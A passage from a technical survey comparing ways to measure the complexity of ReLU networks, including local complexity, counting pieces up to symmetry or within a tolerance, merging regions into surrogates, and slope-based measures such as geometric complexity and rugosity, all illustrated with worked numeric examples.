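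A single unit shows where the gradient comes from. Let y = v·max(0, wx − β), which has a breakpoint at x = β/w. If noise shifts the threshold by s, the breakpoint shifts by s/w. A larger |w| therefore packs the possible breakpoints into a shorter interval and raises their density by the same factor. This gives f(x) = |w|ρ(wx), where ρ is the density of the noisy threshold. The output weight v does not affect this density. With w = 2, β = 2 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, the density is about 8 per unit of length at the breakpoint x = 1, and only about 0.003 at x = 1.2.

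Local complexity also has a weakness: it depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself, which isn't true of the number of linear regions. If we divide the single unit's w and β by 10 and multiply its v by 10, the function stays the same, but the same amount of noise moves the breakpoint ten times as far. At x = 1.2, the density rises from 0.003 to about 0.74.

The formula makes local complexity practical to estimate, because one can sample data points, draw noise for the biases and compute the gradient of each unit without finding any regions. Patel and Montúfar simplify the formula by dropping the last factor, so their estimate is, strictly speaking, an upper bound. This makes little difference in wide networks, because a unit in a fully connected network is cut off from the output only when every unit in some later layer is off. In the wider of two four-layer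 networks they trained on MNIST, they found no units cut off in this way at any point in training.

### Does low local complexity imply a flat function?

Patel and Montúfar also connect local complexity to the average norm of the network's gradient over the data, which they call its total variation (TV). For a network with L layers, they prove that

$$\mathrm{TV}\cdot\frac{L\,c_\eta}{\max_l C_l}\;-\;\xi_\eta\;-\;B\,C_{\mathrm{grad}}C_{\mathrm{bias}}\;\le\;\mathrm{LC}.$$

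C_l is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer l, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. B is the expected number of units cut off from the output, and C_grad and C_bias are upper limits on the units' gradients and on the density of the noisy thresholds. The distance η can be any positive number. The constant c_η is the density of the noise at η, e^(−η²/2σ²)/(√(2π)σ), and ξ_η corrects for inputs at which a unit's sum is farther than η from its threshold.

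The proof has two parts. First, a network's gradient can be large only if the units in each layer have large gradients or the layers after them amplify changes strongly, which is why C_l appears. Second, units with large gradients add a lot to the local complexity if their sums lie near their thresholds, which is why c_η and ξ_η appear.

The function y = max(0, 100x + 100), with data between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, is an apparent counterexample to the theorem. Its only breakpoint is at x = −1, so on the data it is the steep affine function 100x + 100, and TV is 100. The unit's sum, 100x, is at least 100 above its threshold of −100, which is 1,000 standard deviations of the noise, so LC is effectively zero.

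The inequality still holds because of η. If η is below 100, every data point is farther than η from the threshold, and the correction ξ_η cancels the first term. If η is 200, all the data points are close enough, but c_η is about e^(−2,000,000), which makes the first term nearly zero. If the steepness came from the output weight instead, as in y = 100·max(0, x + 1), C_l would be 100 and would cancel the steepness. The bound holds in every case, but it doesn't limit how steep the function is. Low local complexity indicates small gradients only in networks whose units often come near their thresholds on the data and whose later layers don't amplify much.

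Patel and Montúfar also study the number of independent directions in which a layer's output changes when the input moves slightly. They call the average of this number over the data the local rank, and prove that low local rank limits local complexity if the units' gradients are bounded. They tested the connection on networks that learned to map 100 random inputs to two outputs. Over six runs, the correlation between local complexity and local rank was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. On other datasets, local rank changed in more complicated ways. They also prove a bound on local complexity based on the size of the weights. Consistent with this bound, networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights typically had lower local complexity.

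### Regions move away from the data late in training

Patel and Montúfar wanted to explain a finding from *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024). In grokking, a network starts to do well on new examples long after its error on the training examples has fallen almost to zero. Humayun and colleagues report it in practical settings, such as a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, and describe a similar delay in robustness to adversarial examples. Late in training, the linear regions move away from the training points and toward the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. The function becomes smoother around the training points, and robustness rises.

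This is compatible with the nearly constant counts that Hanin and Rolnick found, because they counted along whole lines and planes, where regions can move without changing the total. Their MNIST runs lasted only 20 passes through the training data, which may be too short for the late phase to appear. The distance to the nearest boundary was similar at training points, test points and random points, so in those runs the regions hadn't yet noticeably moved away from the data.

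Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late change on 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with four layers of 200 units each. They started with weights twice as large as usual, a common choice in studies of grokking. Late in training, the local complexity and the average gradient norm both fell, while accuracy on adversarial examples rose. This fits their theorem, since common attacks follow the gradient and change the output less when it is small.

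The link between the two measures is weaker at the standard initial scale. Local complexity still fell as robustness rose, but the average gradient norm sometimes increased. Patel and Montúfar attribute this to growth in the Lipschitz constants C_l. When they divided the norm by an estimate of these constants, the quotient fell along with local complexity. Eight repeated runs gave similar results.

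Their estimate, which they describe as crude, multiplies the weight matrices as if every unit were on, and the result can be far too low. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has slopes of 1 and −1, but its weights multiply out to 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. The explanation is plausible but not settled. The experiment shows that local complexity can track robustness when the average gradient norm does not, but it can't show that the drop in local complexity causes the robustness, because both could result from some other change in the weights.

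*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* adds evidence that, after training, the count depends on where it is taken. It compares segments between two examples of the same class, between examples of different classes, and off the data manifold. The effect of training on the number of switches along these segments depended strongly on the classes.

### Boundaries that barely bend the function

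Counting only the regions near the data doesn't answer the critics' original complaint. Local complexity weights a boundary by its extent and by how likely it is to lie near the data, but not by how much the network's gradient changes across it. In the formula, a unit's effect on the output enters only as a factor of 0 or 1, so a boundary where the gradient changes by a millionth counts as much as one where the gradient reverses direction.

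For example, dividing the output weights of the first section's three-unit network by 1,000 left it almost constant between −1 and 4. Its local complexity stays the same, because the output weights don't enter the formula.

Defenders of the measure can cite the theorem above, by which local complexity limits how much the function varies relative to how strongly the later layers can amplify a change. The theorem bounds the average gradient norm divided by the Lipschitz constants of the later layers. Dividing the output weights by 1,000 divides both by 1,000 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the theorem cannot distinguish the nearly constant network from the original.

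A stronger reply is that local complexity is practical to compute. Counting a trained network's regions exactly is hard in general, while local complexity needs only gradients at a sample of inputs, and it tracked robustness through late training in the MNIST experiments. A measure that ignores the size of slope jumps can still be useful if trained networks rarely have very small ones, but that has to be checked on real networks because it can't be derived from the formula.

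## The case for counting only pieces that differ

If a network computes the same linear function in several parts of its input space, the region count includes every copy. Some researchers accept counting as a measure of complexity but think a repeated piece should count once. Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier (2020) argue for this in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* by comparing two architectures that have similar maximum region counts, although one can represent strictly fewer functions than the other.

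### Two architectures that the region count barely separates

A permutation-invariant network gives the same output whatever the order of its inputs, which suits data that come as an unordered set. Takai and colleagues study a design by Zaheer and colleagues (2017) with one hidden layer. For n inputs, the hidden units form m groups of n. Unit j of a group computes

a·x_j + b·(sum of the other inputs) + c,

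and all n units of the group share the same a, b and c. The output layer gives every unit in a group the same weight. Swapping two inputs therefore swaps two units in each group and leaves the output unchanged.

A fully connected network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded area if it has enough units. The invariant network can approximate only functions that don't depend on the order of the inputs, so it cannot approximate even x₁ − x₂.

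The region count barely reflects this difference. With mn hidden units each, both architectures have a maximum region count that grows like m^n as m increases. Takai and colleagues prove that the coefficient of m^n is at least e^n/(2√(2n)) for the fully connected network and at least 2^(5n/4)/(n√2) for the invariant one. With two inputs, both have the same maximum of 2m² + m + 1 regions.

### Counting up to rigid motion

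Takai and colleagues define a piece as a region together with the affine function on it. Two pieces are equivalent if some rigid motion φ (a shift, rotation, reflection or combination of these) carries the first region onto the second and f₁(x) = f₂(φ(x)) throughout the first region. Their measure is the number of classes of equivalent pieces. They compare this to counting the colors in a digital image instead of the pixels.

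Their worked example is an invariant network with two inputs and two groups of two units. Its units change state along four lines:

- 2x + y/2 = 3
- x/2 + 2y = 3
- −x + 6y = 0
- 6x − y = 0

The lines cut the plane into 11 regions, the most that four lines can make. Swapping x and y reflects the plane across the diagonal x = y and maps the four lines onto one another. The diagonal passes through three regions, each of which is its own mirror image. The other eight form four mirrored pairs, so the new measure is 3 + 4 = 7.

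The reduction becomes very large as the number of inputs grows. Sorting the inputs does not change the output of an invariant network, so every class has a representative among sorted inputs. Units within a group differ only in the term (a − b)·x_j, so when the inputs are sorted, the units that are on form an unbroken run from one end of the list. Each group therefore has at most n + 1 possible patterns, and the whole network has at most (n + 1)^m classes.

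With ten inputs and 20 hidden units (m = 2), a fully connected network can have 616,666 regions, while the invariant network has at most 11² = 121 classes. Takai and colleagues use a different argument to prove a looser bound, (n + α)!/(α! n!) with α = m(m/(m − 1))^(m−1), which gives 1,001 here. For a fixed m, both bounds grow polynomially with n, whereas the maximum for the fully connected network grows exponentially.

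The new measure separates the architectures less well if n stays fixed and m grows. Reordering n inputs can produce at most n! copies of a region, so the number of classes is at least the number of regions divided by n! and still grows like m^n. With two inputs, the invariant network can have m² + m + 1 classes, compared with 2m² + m + 1 for the fully connected one. So the measure removes the redundancy due to symmetry, but it still grows with width at the rate that prompted the complaint.

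Deep networks keep their advantage over shallow ones under the new measure. The folding construction by Montúfar and colleagues copies the same pattern into equal cubes, which would make many pieces equivalent. Takai and colleagues vary the widths of the folds so that the cells become boxes of different volumes. No rigid motion can match two boxes with different volumes, so the measure has the same exponential lower bound as the ordinary count. They prove a similar result for deep permutation-invariant networks, whose measure can grow like the product of the layer sizes m₁⋯m_L raised to the n-th power. For a shallow invariant network with the same number of units, the sum of those sizes replaces the product.

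### Exact matching is fragile

The trick with unequal volumes also shows a weakness in counting classes. The ten-fold tent from the section on architectures has 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. They all have the same width, and each is a shifted or mirrored copy of the first, so they form one class. If we move the breakpoints by tiny, different amounts so that no two pieces have exactly the same width, the number of classes rises to 1,024, although the graph looks the same.

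In fully connected networks, a small perturbation like this can always make the volumes differ. Takai and colleagues use this fact to prove that the maximum of their measure equals the maximum region count for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. The same fact means that the measure will rarely merge pieces in a trained fully connected network, because nothing in training pushes two pieces to match exactly. The invariant network keeps its symmetry however we change its shared weights, so the measure is best suited to symmetries built into an architecture.

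The measure also gives little information about how much a function varies. Between −1 and 4, the three-unit network from the first section has four pieces in three classes, since the pieces on either side of zero are mirror images. Dividing its output weights by 1,000 makes the network nearly constant, but it still has three classes. The measure counts two pieces as different even if their slopes differ only in the sixth decimal place.

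### Pieces needed within a tolerance

The obvious fix is to choose an acceptable error ε and count the fewest affine pieces needed to approximate the function to within ε. This count, the pieces needed within tolerance, ignores differences too small to matter. It also depends only on the function, so it stays the same when a network computes that function with different weights.

For a smooth curve with one input, a simple rule gives the approximate number. Suppose that we replace the curve over a short interval of length h by a chord, the straight line joining its two end points. Over a short interval the curve is nearly a parabola with constant second derivative f″. At a distance s from the left end, the gap between chord and parabola is

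$$\frac{|f''|\,s(h-s)}{2}.$$

The gap is largest at the midpoint, s = h/2, where it equals |f″|h²/8. Setting this equal to ε gives the longest chord we can use, h = √(8ε/|f″|). Each unit of length then needs 1/h chords, and adding these up over the interval gives

$$N(\varepsilon)\approx\int\sqrt{\frac{|f''(x)|}{8\varepsilon}}\;dx.$$

For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the second derivative is 2. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the rule gives √(2/0.08) = 5 chords of length 0.2. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter doubles the number of chords. A function needs more and shorter chords where it curves more strongly.

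Chords aren't quite the best choice, because they have to touch the curve at both ends. The chords of x² lie above the curve, so lowering them by half the largest gap splits the error evenly above and below it. This halves the maximum error for pieces of a given length, or reduces the number of pieces needed for a given error by a factor of about √2. Approximating x² to within 0.01 then takes a minimum of four pieces. The chord rule is still useful because the factor is modest and N depends on ε and the curvature in the same way under both methods.

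A ReLU network is affine on each piece, but many small bends in the same direction add up to a curve. Suppose a network has 1,000 pieces of equal width between 0 and 1, and its slope rises by 0.002 at each breakpoint, from about 0 to about 2. Neighboring pieces are almost identical, and the network nearly coincides with x². A surrogate with about five pieces can match it to within about 0.01, but a surrogate with one piece can't. Small differences between neighbors, which a later section measures in trained networks, therefore don't guarantee that the whole function is close to a single affine map.

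### What changes with more inputs

With d inputs, the error over a piece of width h still grows like h², so the width has to shrink like √ε. But filling a block of input space takes about 1/h^d pieces, so the number of pieces grows like ε^(−d/2). With ten inputs, a tenfold smaller error requires about 100,000 times as many pieces. If the function curves in only k directions, pieces can be long in all the others, and the number of pieces grows like ε^(−k/2).

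The minimum number of pieces can also be a poor guide to how hard a function is to describe. For example, if ten inputs each lie between 0 and 1, approximating each input's square with 16 chords gives the sum of the squares to within 0.01. This approximation is affine on every cell of a grid with 16 divisions per input, so describing it region by region takes 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, pieces. Describing it as a sum of ten functions of one input takes only 160. Allowing a tolerance removes insignificant differences between pieces, but not the redundancy that comes from combining simple parts.

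### Comparing a network with what its target needs

In December 2025, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner proposed a definition of sparsity based on the same idea, in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*. They object to the usual definitions, which count weights or the share of weights removed, because one can change these numbers without changing how well the network approximates its target. Their alternative has two parts:

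- The region inefficiency is the network's expected number of linear regions divided by the fewest regions that any continuous piecewise linear function needs to approximate the target within a tolerance ε₀.
- A network is sparse for that target if its own error is at most αε₀ and its region inefficiency is at most c, where α and c are limits chosen in advance.

For networks with one input and one output, Kogan and colleagues also prove how many breakpoints to expect at random initialization. As the layers become very wide, the average over the whole line approaches one breakpoint per hidden unit. Their formula also gives the average for an interval. For example, in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and biases of standard deviation 1, a first-layer unit has a breakpoint between 0 and 1 with probability of about 0.30, and a second-layer unit adds 0.25 breakpoints there on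 average. The network should therefore have about 56 regions on the interval. Approximating x² within 0.01 requires four regions, so the region inefficiency is about 14.

The definition doesn't make clear which region count to use. Its error condition makes sense only for a network that has learned the target, but the theorem gives the expected count before training. Kogan and colleagues also claim that two networks with the same function on an interval have the same inefficiency there. This holds if the ratio uses each network's actual region count, but an average over random starting weights would depend on the architecture. For a surrogate, the most useful reading is to treat the trained network itself as the target and divide its actual region count by the number of pieces needed to approximate it within tolerance. Kogan and colleagues have not yet applied the definition to concrete examples,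 and extending the theorem to more inputs remains an open problem.

### Merging the regions of trained networks

Another line of work tries to shorten the list of a trained network's affine maps. In *TropEx*, Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu focus on the coefficients of the linear terms rather than the number of regions. They use data to extract the terms systematically, with an algorithm inspired by tropical algebra, in which taking a maximum replaces addition and ordinary addition replaces multiplication. *TropNNC* (2024), a paper on network compression, explains that polynomials in this algebra correspond to convex piecewise linear functions, and their quotients to all continuous piecewise linear functions.

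Since division becomes subtraction, every ReLU network with one output is a difference of two maxima. For the three-unit network of the first section, it is

y = max(4 − x, 4 + x, 1 + 2x) − max(0, 4x − 4).

Each of the network's four affine maps is one term from the first list minus one term from the second. For x between 1 and 3, for example, the map is (4 + x) − (4x − 4) = 8 − 3x. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) studies how the number of such terms relates to the number of linear regions, and provides software that converts trained networks into this form and counts their regions exactly. Trimmel and colleagues found that convolutional and fully connected networks differ significantly in how they use linear regions to generalize to new data.

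Shortening the list requires a rule for deciding which maps are similar enough to share. The merging method by Sudjianto and colleagues works as follows:

1. List the activation regions that contain training examples, with the affine map of each.
2. Call two regions neighbors if the average positions of their training examples are close.
3. Repeatedly merge neighboring regions whose slopes and intercepts are similar, until K groups remain. A search over values from 1 to 20 selects K.
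4. Add groups with few examples (30 is the suggested threshold) to the nearest large group.
5. Fit a new linear or logistic model to the training examples in each group.

They tested the method on four datasets. The region counts in the table come from one network per dataset, and the other columns are averages over 100 runs. The score is mean squared error for the regression tasks (lower is better) and AUC for the classification tasks (higher is better). AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

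| Dataset | Regions with training examples | Groups after merging | Test score of the network | Test score after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave, one input | 64 | 10.3 | error 0.0486 | error 0.0721 |
| Two concentric circles | 530 | 9.4 | AUC 0.917 | AUC 0.872 |
| Boston house prices | 155 | 4.0 | error 0.0074 | error 0.0079 |
| FICO credit data | 7,423 | 1.6 | AUC 0.800 | AUC 0.805 |

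The result is most striking on the credit data, where the network had almost as many regions as the roughly 7,900 training examples. In 98 percent of these regions, all the examples belonged to one class. In the run that Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate, merging left a single group, so one logistic regression replaced the whole list with no loss of test accuracy. Merging reduced accuracy considerably more on the wave and the circles, which fits the tolerance rule, since these targets are strongly curved and a few flat pieces approximate them poorly.

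Sudjianto and colleagues also tried the method on home loans. They balanced the data so that half of the borrowers had defaulted, and trained a network with two layers of five units. It had 62 regions, of which 14 contained a single example or a single class. Merging reduced them to three groups:

- The largest group held 85 percent of the examples and a mix of defaults and non-defaults. The credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house mattered most.
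- A group of borrowers with poor credit mostly defaulted, and the most important variable was whether they were already behind on payments.
- A small group with good credit mostly repaid, and it mattered whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis.

The reported test AUC rose from 0.8316 to 0.8388 after merging. But elsewhere the paper gives the original network's test AUC as 0.8429, which would mean merging slightly reduced it. Either way, the change is small. The three groups also don't fully replace the original network, because a lookup table still uses it to assign each borrower to a group.

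Flattening the network into a single hidden layer avoids the lookup. Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, turns each affine map of a deep network into one hidden unit of a new network and fits only the output layer, by logistic regression. He then removes hidden units using penalized regression. In his initial tests, the flattened networks showed no apparent loss of accuracy. Sudjianto and colleagues flatten after merging and then train the small network further. On the home loans, a network with three hidden units reached a test AUC of 0.8368. On the wave, flattened networks had an average error of 0.084, against 0.335 for equally small networks trained from random weights. The merged maps are therefore a better starting point than random weights, even if they lose some of the original accuracy.

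All these scores measure accuracy on the task, not fidelity to the network. The merging method refits its models to the true labels, so they can be more accurate than the network by giving different outputs. Two credit models with the same AUC can also rank many individual applicants differently. The credit results support the claim that the data didn't need thousands of regions, but they don't establish that three models, or one, reproduce what the network computes. Showing that would require comparing their outputs with the network's on the same inputs.

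### The objection that the tolerance is arbitrary

Defenders of the region count can object that the number of pieces needed to approximate a function within a tolerance ε depends on the choice of ε and on how error is measured. Changing ε can even reverse which of two functions counts as more complex. Suppose one function is |x| between −1 and 1, which has two pieces, and another zigzags between 0 and 0.01 in 1,000 pieces. With a tolerance of 0.01, the first needs two pieces and the second needs one. With a tolerance of 0.001, the first still needs two, but the second needs all 1,000.

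The measure of error matters just as much. Suppose a function is zero between 0 and 1 except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.002. A surrogate needs four pieces to keep the largest error within 0.01, but the constant 0 is enough to keep the average error below 0.01. A lender explaining individual decisions would care about an applicant whose data fall inside the spike, while someone forecasting total defaults might not.

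For surrogates, the reply is that the tolerance is part of the task. Anyone who uses a simplified model in place of a network has already accepted some error, and it is better to state that error than to leave it implicit. In the merging method, selecting the number of groups amounts to choosing a tolerance. Someone with no particular use in mind can report the number of pieces for a range of tolerances. For a network with one input on a bounded interval, this number rises to the count of linear regions as the tolerance ε approaches zero. The objection is stronger when the aim is to compare architectures before training, because there is no particular function to approximate and no user to say how much error is acceptable.

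## The case for measuring slopes and sensitivity instead

Merging similar pieces still measures complexity by counting pieces. Other researchers prefer to measure how much the output changes as the input moves, regardless of the number of pieces. LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019) note in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation* that an infinitely wide network, which theorists use to study training, can have infinitely many regions while the total change in its slopes stays finite. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) observe in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* that large networks often keep working after heavy compression, which suggests that counting every region overstates their nonlinearity.

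The proposed measures are based on the size of the slope, the change in the slope, or the distance from a straight line. The three-unit network from the first section can illustrate all three, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 4. Its slope is −1 between −1 and 0, 1 between 0 and 1, −3 between 1 and 3, and −2 between 3 and 4.

### How steep the function is

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. In a ReLU network it contains the slopes of the local affine map. Its Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, average this norm over test inputs:

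$$\text{average Jacobian norm}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|J(x)\|_F\big].$$

They justify using the Frobenius norm by considering a little random noise added to the input. If the noise in each coordinate is independent with mean zero and variance s², the output changes by about J times the noise. The products of different coordinates' noise average to zero, so the expected squared change is about s²‖J‖_F². The norm therefore measures the response to a typical small disturbance rather than the worst one. For the three-unit network, the average is (1 + 1 + 3·2 + 2)/5 = 2.

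Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, average the squared norm over a dataset D and name the result geometric complexity:

$$\mathrm{GC}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

In the example, geometric complexity is (1 + 1 + 9·2 + 4)/5 = 4.8. In a ReLU network, each region contributes its squared slopes multiplied by its share of the data, so splitting one region into a thousand with the same slopes leaves geometric complexity unchanged. With one input and small slopes, geometric complexity also tracks the length of the function's graph, because √(1 + f′²) is then about 1 + f′²/2. Dherin and colleagues object that the number of linear pieces measures a function independently of its task. This is a fair objection to counting pieces over the whole input space, but not to counting them near the data.

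The Lipschitz constant K is the most a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. For the three-unit network, K is 3, the size of its steepest slope. For a network with d inputs and k outputs, geometric complexity is at most K² times the smaller of d and k. It can be far below this bound, since a network may be steep only where there are no data.

Dherin and colleagues point out that only loose upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are available for deep networks. One such bound is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. Even for the three-unit network, this bound is √6 × 3, or about 7.3, which is more than twice the true value.

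### How much the slope changes

A steep function can be as simple as a straight line, so it makes sense to measure how much the slope varies. One option is the variance of the slopes across inputs:

$$\text{slope spread}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|J(x)\|_F^2\big]-\big\|\mathbb{E}[J(x)]\big\|_F^2.$$

The spread of the slopes equals the geometric complexity minus the squared size of the average slope. In the example, the average slope is −1.6, so the spread is 4.8 − 2.56 = 2.24. The spread is also the smallest mean squared error that a single affine map can achieve in matching the slopes.

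Another option is to add up the sizes of the slope jumps. With one input, this total slope change is

$$V=\int |f''(x)|\,dx,$$

where a sharp bend contributes its slope jump. The three-unit network has jumps of 2, −4 and 1, so V = 7.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, connect this quantity to the size of the weights in networks with one input and one hidden layer. A unit a·max(0, wx + b) bends the function by |a||w|. Multiplying w and b by a positive constant and dividing a by it leaves the function unchanged, but affects the common weight penalty ½(a² + w²). The penalty is smallest when |a| = |w|, and it then equals |a||w|, the size of the bend. Savarese and colleagues prove that the smallest total penalty for a function f, over networks of any width, is

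$$\max\left(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\right).$$

The second term penalizes steep affine functions. The function 100x has no bends, but a network with one hidden layer needs two units to represent it, as 100·max(0, x) − 100·max(0, −x), which gives a penalty of 200. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) remove this penalty in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* by adding a linear unit whose weights are not penalized.

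The theory also extends to several inputs, where it becomes less intuitive. Each unit in a single hidden layer bends the function along an entire hyperplane. A pyramid standing on a flat plain has only a few pieces, but its edges have finite length, so a network with one hidden layer can approximate it arbitrarily well only if the total size of its weights grows without limit. Ongie and colleagues describe a function of two inputs that has this problem with one hidden layer but needs only small weights with two hidden layers. With several inputs, then, the total weight size needed is no longer just the sum of the slope jumps.

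Penalizing this quantity also tends to limit the number of pieces. Savarese and colleagues prove that when a network with one input is fitted to N points under the weight penalty, at least one best solution has at most N + 1 pieces. *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) penalizes a closely related norm to select networks with finitely many units. But the best solution need not be unique, because a gradual bend incurs the same penalty as an abrupt one. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units to fit the same ten points, the networks learned different functions, but both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35.

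Total slope change also limits how many pieces a surrogate needs. Suppose that the slope changes by v in total over a stretch of length h. A chord across the stretch then misses the function by at most hv/4, and the worst case is a single bend in the middle. If we make each chord as long as the tolerance ε allows, an interval of length ℓ takes at most

$$1+\sqrt{\frac{\ell V}{4\varepsilon}}$$

chords, however many linear regions the function has. For the three-unit network and a tolerance of 0.01, this gives at most 30 chords, although four are enough. After dividing the output weights by 1,000, it gives at most one.

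For networks with many inputs, LeJeune and colleagues measure how the slopes change close to the data and name the result rugosity, meaning roughness. They start from n data points and choose m random unit directions u at each one, along the manifold on which the data lie. Then they take a small step ε in each direction and compare the slopes A before and after it. The version in their experiments is

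$$\text{rugosity}=\frac{d}{nm\varepsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\|A[x_i+\varepsilon u_j]-A[x_i]\big\|^2,$$

where d is the dimension of the manifold. For smooth networks they use second derivatives directly, and the measure is then zero exactly when the function is affine on the manifold.

In a ReLU network, rugosity depends on the step size. For the three-unit network with ε = 0.1, a step from a random point crosses each bend with probability 0.02. The squared jumps in slope add up to 4 + 16 + 1 = 21, so the expected rugosity is 0.02 × 21/0.01 = 42. Halving the step size doubles this to 84, so rugosity scores are comparable only if they use the same step size.

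In trained networks, the amount that slopes vary can change while their average size stays about the same. LeJeune and colleagues trained a residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) on CIFAR-10, with and without shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Adding the copies reduced rugosity, which measures how much the slopes vary near the data, from 0.43 to 0.10 on the training images. The average Jacobian norm, which measures how steep the network is, hardly changed, going from 105.0 to 107.3.

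### How far the output strays from a straight line

Gamba and colleagues compare the network with a straight line directly. They take two inputs x₀ and x₁, follow the output along the segment between them, and measure the area between this curve and the straight line joining its end values:

$$\text{absolute deviation}=\|x_1-x_0\|\int_0^1\Big|f(x_t)-\big[(1-t)f(x_0)+t f(x_1)\big]\Big|\,dt,\qquad x_t=x_0+t(x_1-x_0).$$

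If the network has several outputs, the combined area is the square root of the sum of the squares of each output's area.

The three-unit network goes from 5 at x = −1 to −3 at x = 4. At its three breakpoints it lies 0.6, 3.2 and 0.4 above the straight line joining these endpoints, and the area between the network and the line is 6. Dividing this area by the interval's length of 5 gives 1.2, the average error of a one-piece surrogate that matches both end values. Absolute deviation is therefore closer than any measure of slopes to what the user of a surrogate cares about.

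Absolute deviation differs from gradient measures mainly in that it accumulates the effect of the slopes, so rises and falls can cancel. The zigzag from the previous section, which moves between 0 and 0.01 in 1,000 pieces on the unit interval, has slopes of ±10 and a total slope change of almost 20,000, but its absolute deviation is only 0.005. Gamba and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that absolute deviation also reflects the intercepts of the affine pieces. This difference matters less than it seems, because the slopes and breakpoints of a continuous function along a line already determine everything except a constant.

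The sawtooth shows the opposite weakness, because the absolute deviation between 0 and 1 is 0.5 for both a single tent and the ten-fold tent with its 1,024 pieces. The average Jacobian norm is 2 for the single tent and 1,024 for the ten-fold one. Absolute deviation could also distinguish them, but only on lines short enough to resolve the teeth. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that absolute deviation is a one-dimensional estimate and useful only along meaningful directions. Their experiments use short segments between slightly shifted copies of the same image.

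### A steep line and a nearly constant network

The differences are easiest to see with two extreme functions next to the original network, all on the interval from −1 to 4:

| Measure | Three-unit network | Output weights divided by 1,000 | y = 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average Jacobian norm | 2 | 0.002 | 100 |
| Lipschitz constant | 3 | 0.003 | 100 |
| Geometric complexity | 4.8 | 0.0000048 | 10,000 |
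| Slope spread | 2.24 | 0.00000224 | 0 |
| Total slope change | 7 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Rugosity (ε = 0.1) | 42 | 0.000042 | 0 |
| Absolute deviation | 6 | 0.006 | 0 |

The average Jacobian norm, the Lipschitz constant and geometric complexity rank y = 100x as by far the most complex function, although one affine piece copies it exactly. Slope spread, total slope change, rugosity and absolute deviation are all zero for it. Steepness helps predict how errors in the inputs affect the output, but steepness alone is a poor guide to how many affine pieces are needed to imitate the network. All seven measures reflect the fact that the network in the third column is almost constant, and the region count does not.

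### Sampling instead of counting

Like local complexity, average steepness is practical to estimate from a sample of inputs. Dherin and colleagues show that geometric complexity on a batch of data equals the value on the full dataset if the batch has the same share of points in each region. A large random batch roughly meets this condition, so they can track the measure during training. Novak and colleagues computed Jacobian norms for thousands of fully connected networks, some with 65 layers and others with 65,536 units in a layer.

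One can estimate the Jacobian's norm without computing the Jacobian J itself. If u is a random unit direction in d dimensions, the average of ‖Ju‖² is ‖J‖_F²/d, so it is enough to move the input slightly in a few random directions and measure how far the output moves. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) uses a measure of this kind, the variance of the change in the output when Gaussian noise is added to the inputs. On four standard image classifiers, this took about 0.09 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds for the Jacobian.

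Changes in slope take more computation to measure. Novak and colleagues considered adding up the slope changes along a path through the input space, but found that this took too much computation on a densely sampled path, so they counted region crossings instead. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) limits the computation by sampling very few directions. It estimates second derivatives along the data manifold from four copies of each image with slightly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

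### Networks without linear regions

Many networks, including many transformers, use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. One common choice, GELU, outputs x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its graph looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner and has no straight stretch. A network built from GELU units therefore generally has no linear regions to count.

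The slope measures still apply to a single GELU unit, whose slope starts at 0 on the far left, dips to −0.13, rises to 1.13 and settles at 1. Its total slope change is about 1.52, compared with 1 for a ReLU unit. Between −1 and 1, its absolute deviation is 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the ReLU. Both measures are defined for these two similar functions, whereas the region count is two for the ReLU and undefined for the GELU.

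Region counting can be extended to smooth activations by choosing a convention for where regions meet. For the S-shaped tanh function, Novak and colleagues place the boundary between two regions at an input of 0, and they report results qualitatively similar to those for piecewise linear activations. But tanh has no curvature at 0, so this boundary doesn't mark a bend. Counting the linear pieces needed to approximate the function within a tolerance avoids this problem, because it works for any continuous function on a bounded area.

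A measure that can be computed for a smooth network may still not be informative. Novak, Dherin, LeJeune, Gamba and their colleagues tested their measures on fully connected and convolutional networks, mostly image classifiers. Their findings may not carry over to transformers trained on text.

### Dependence on scale and units

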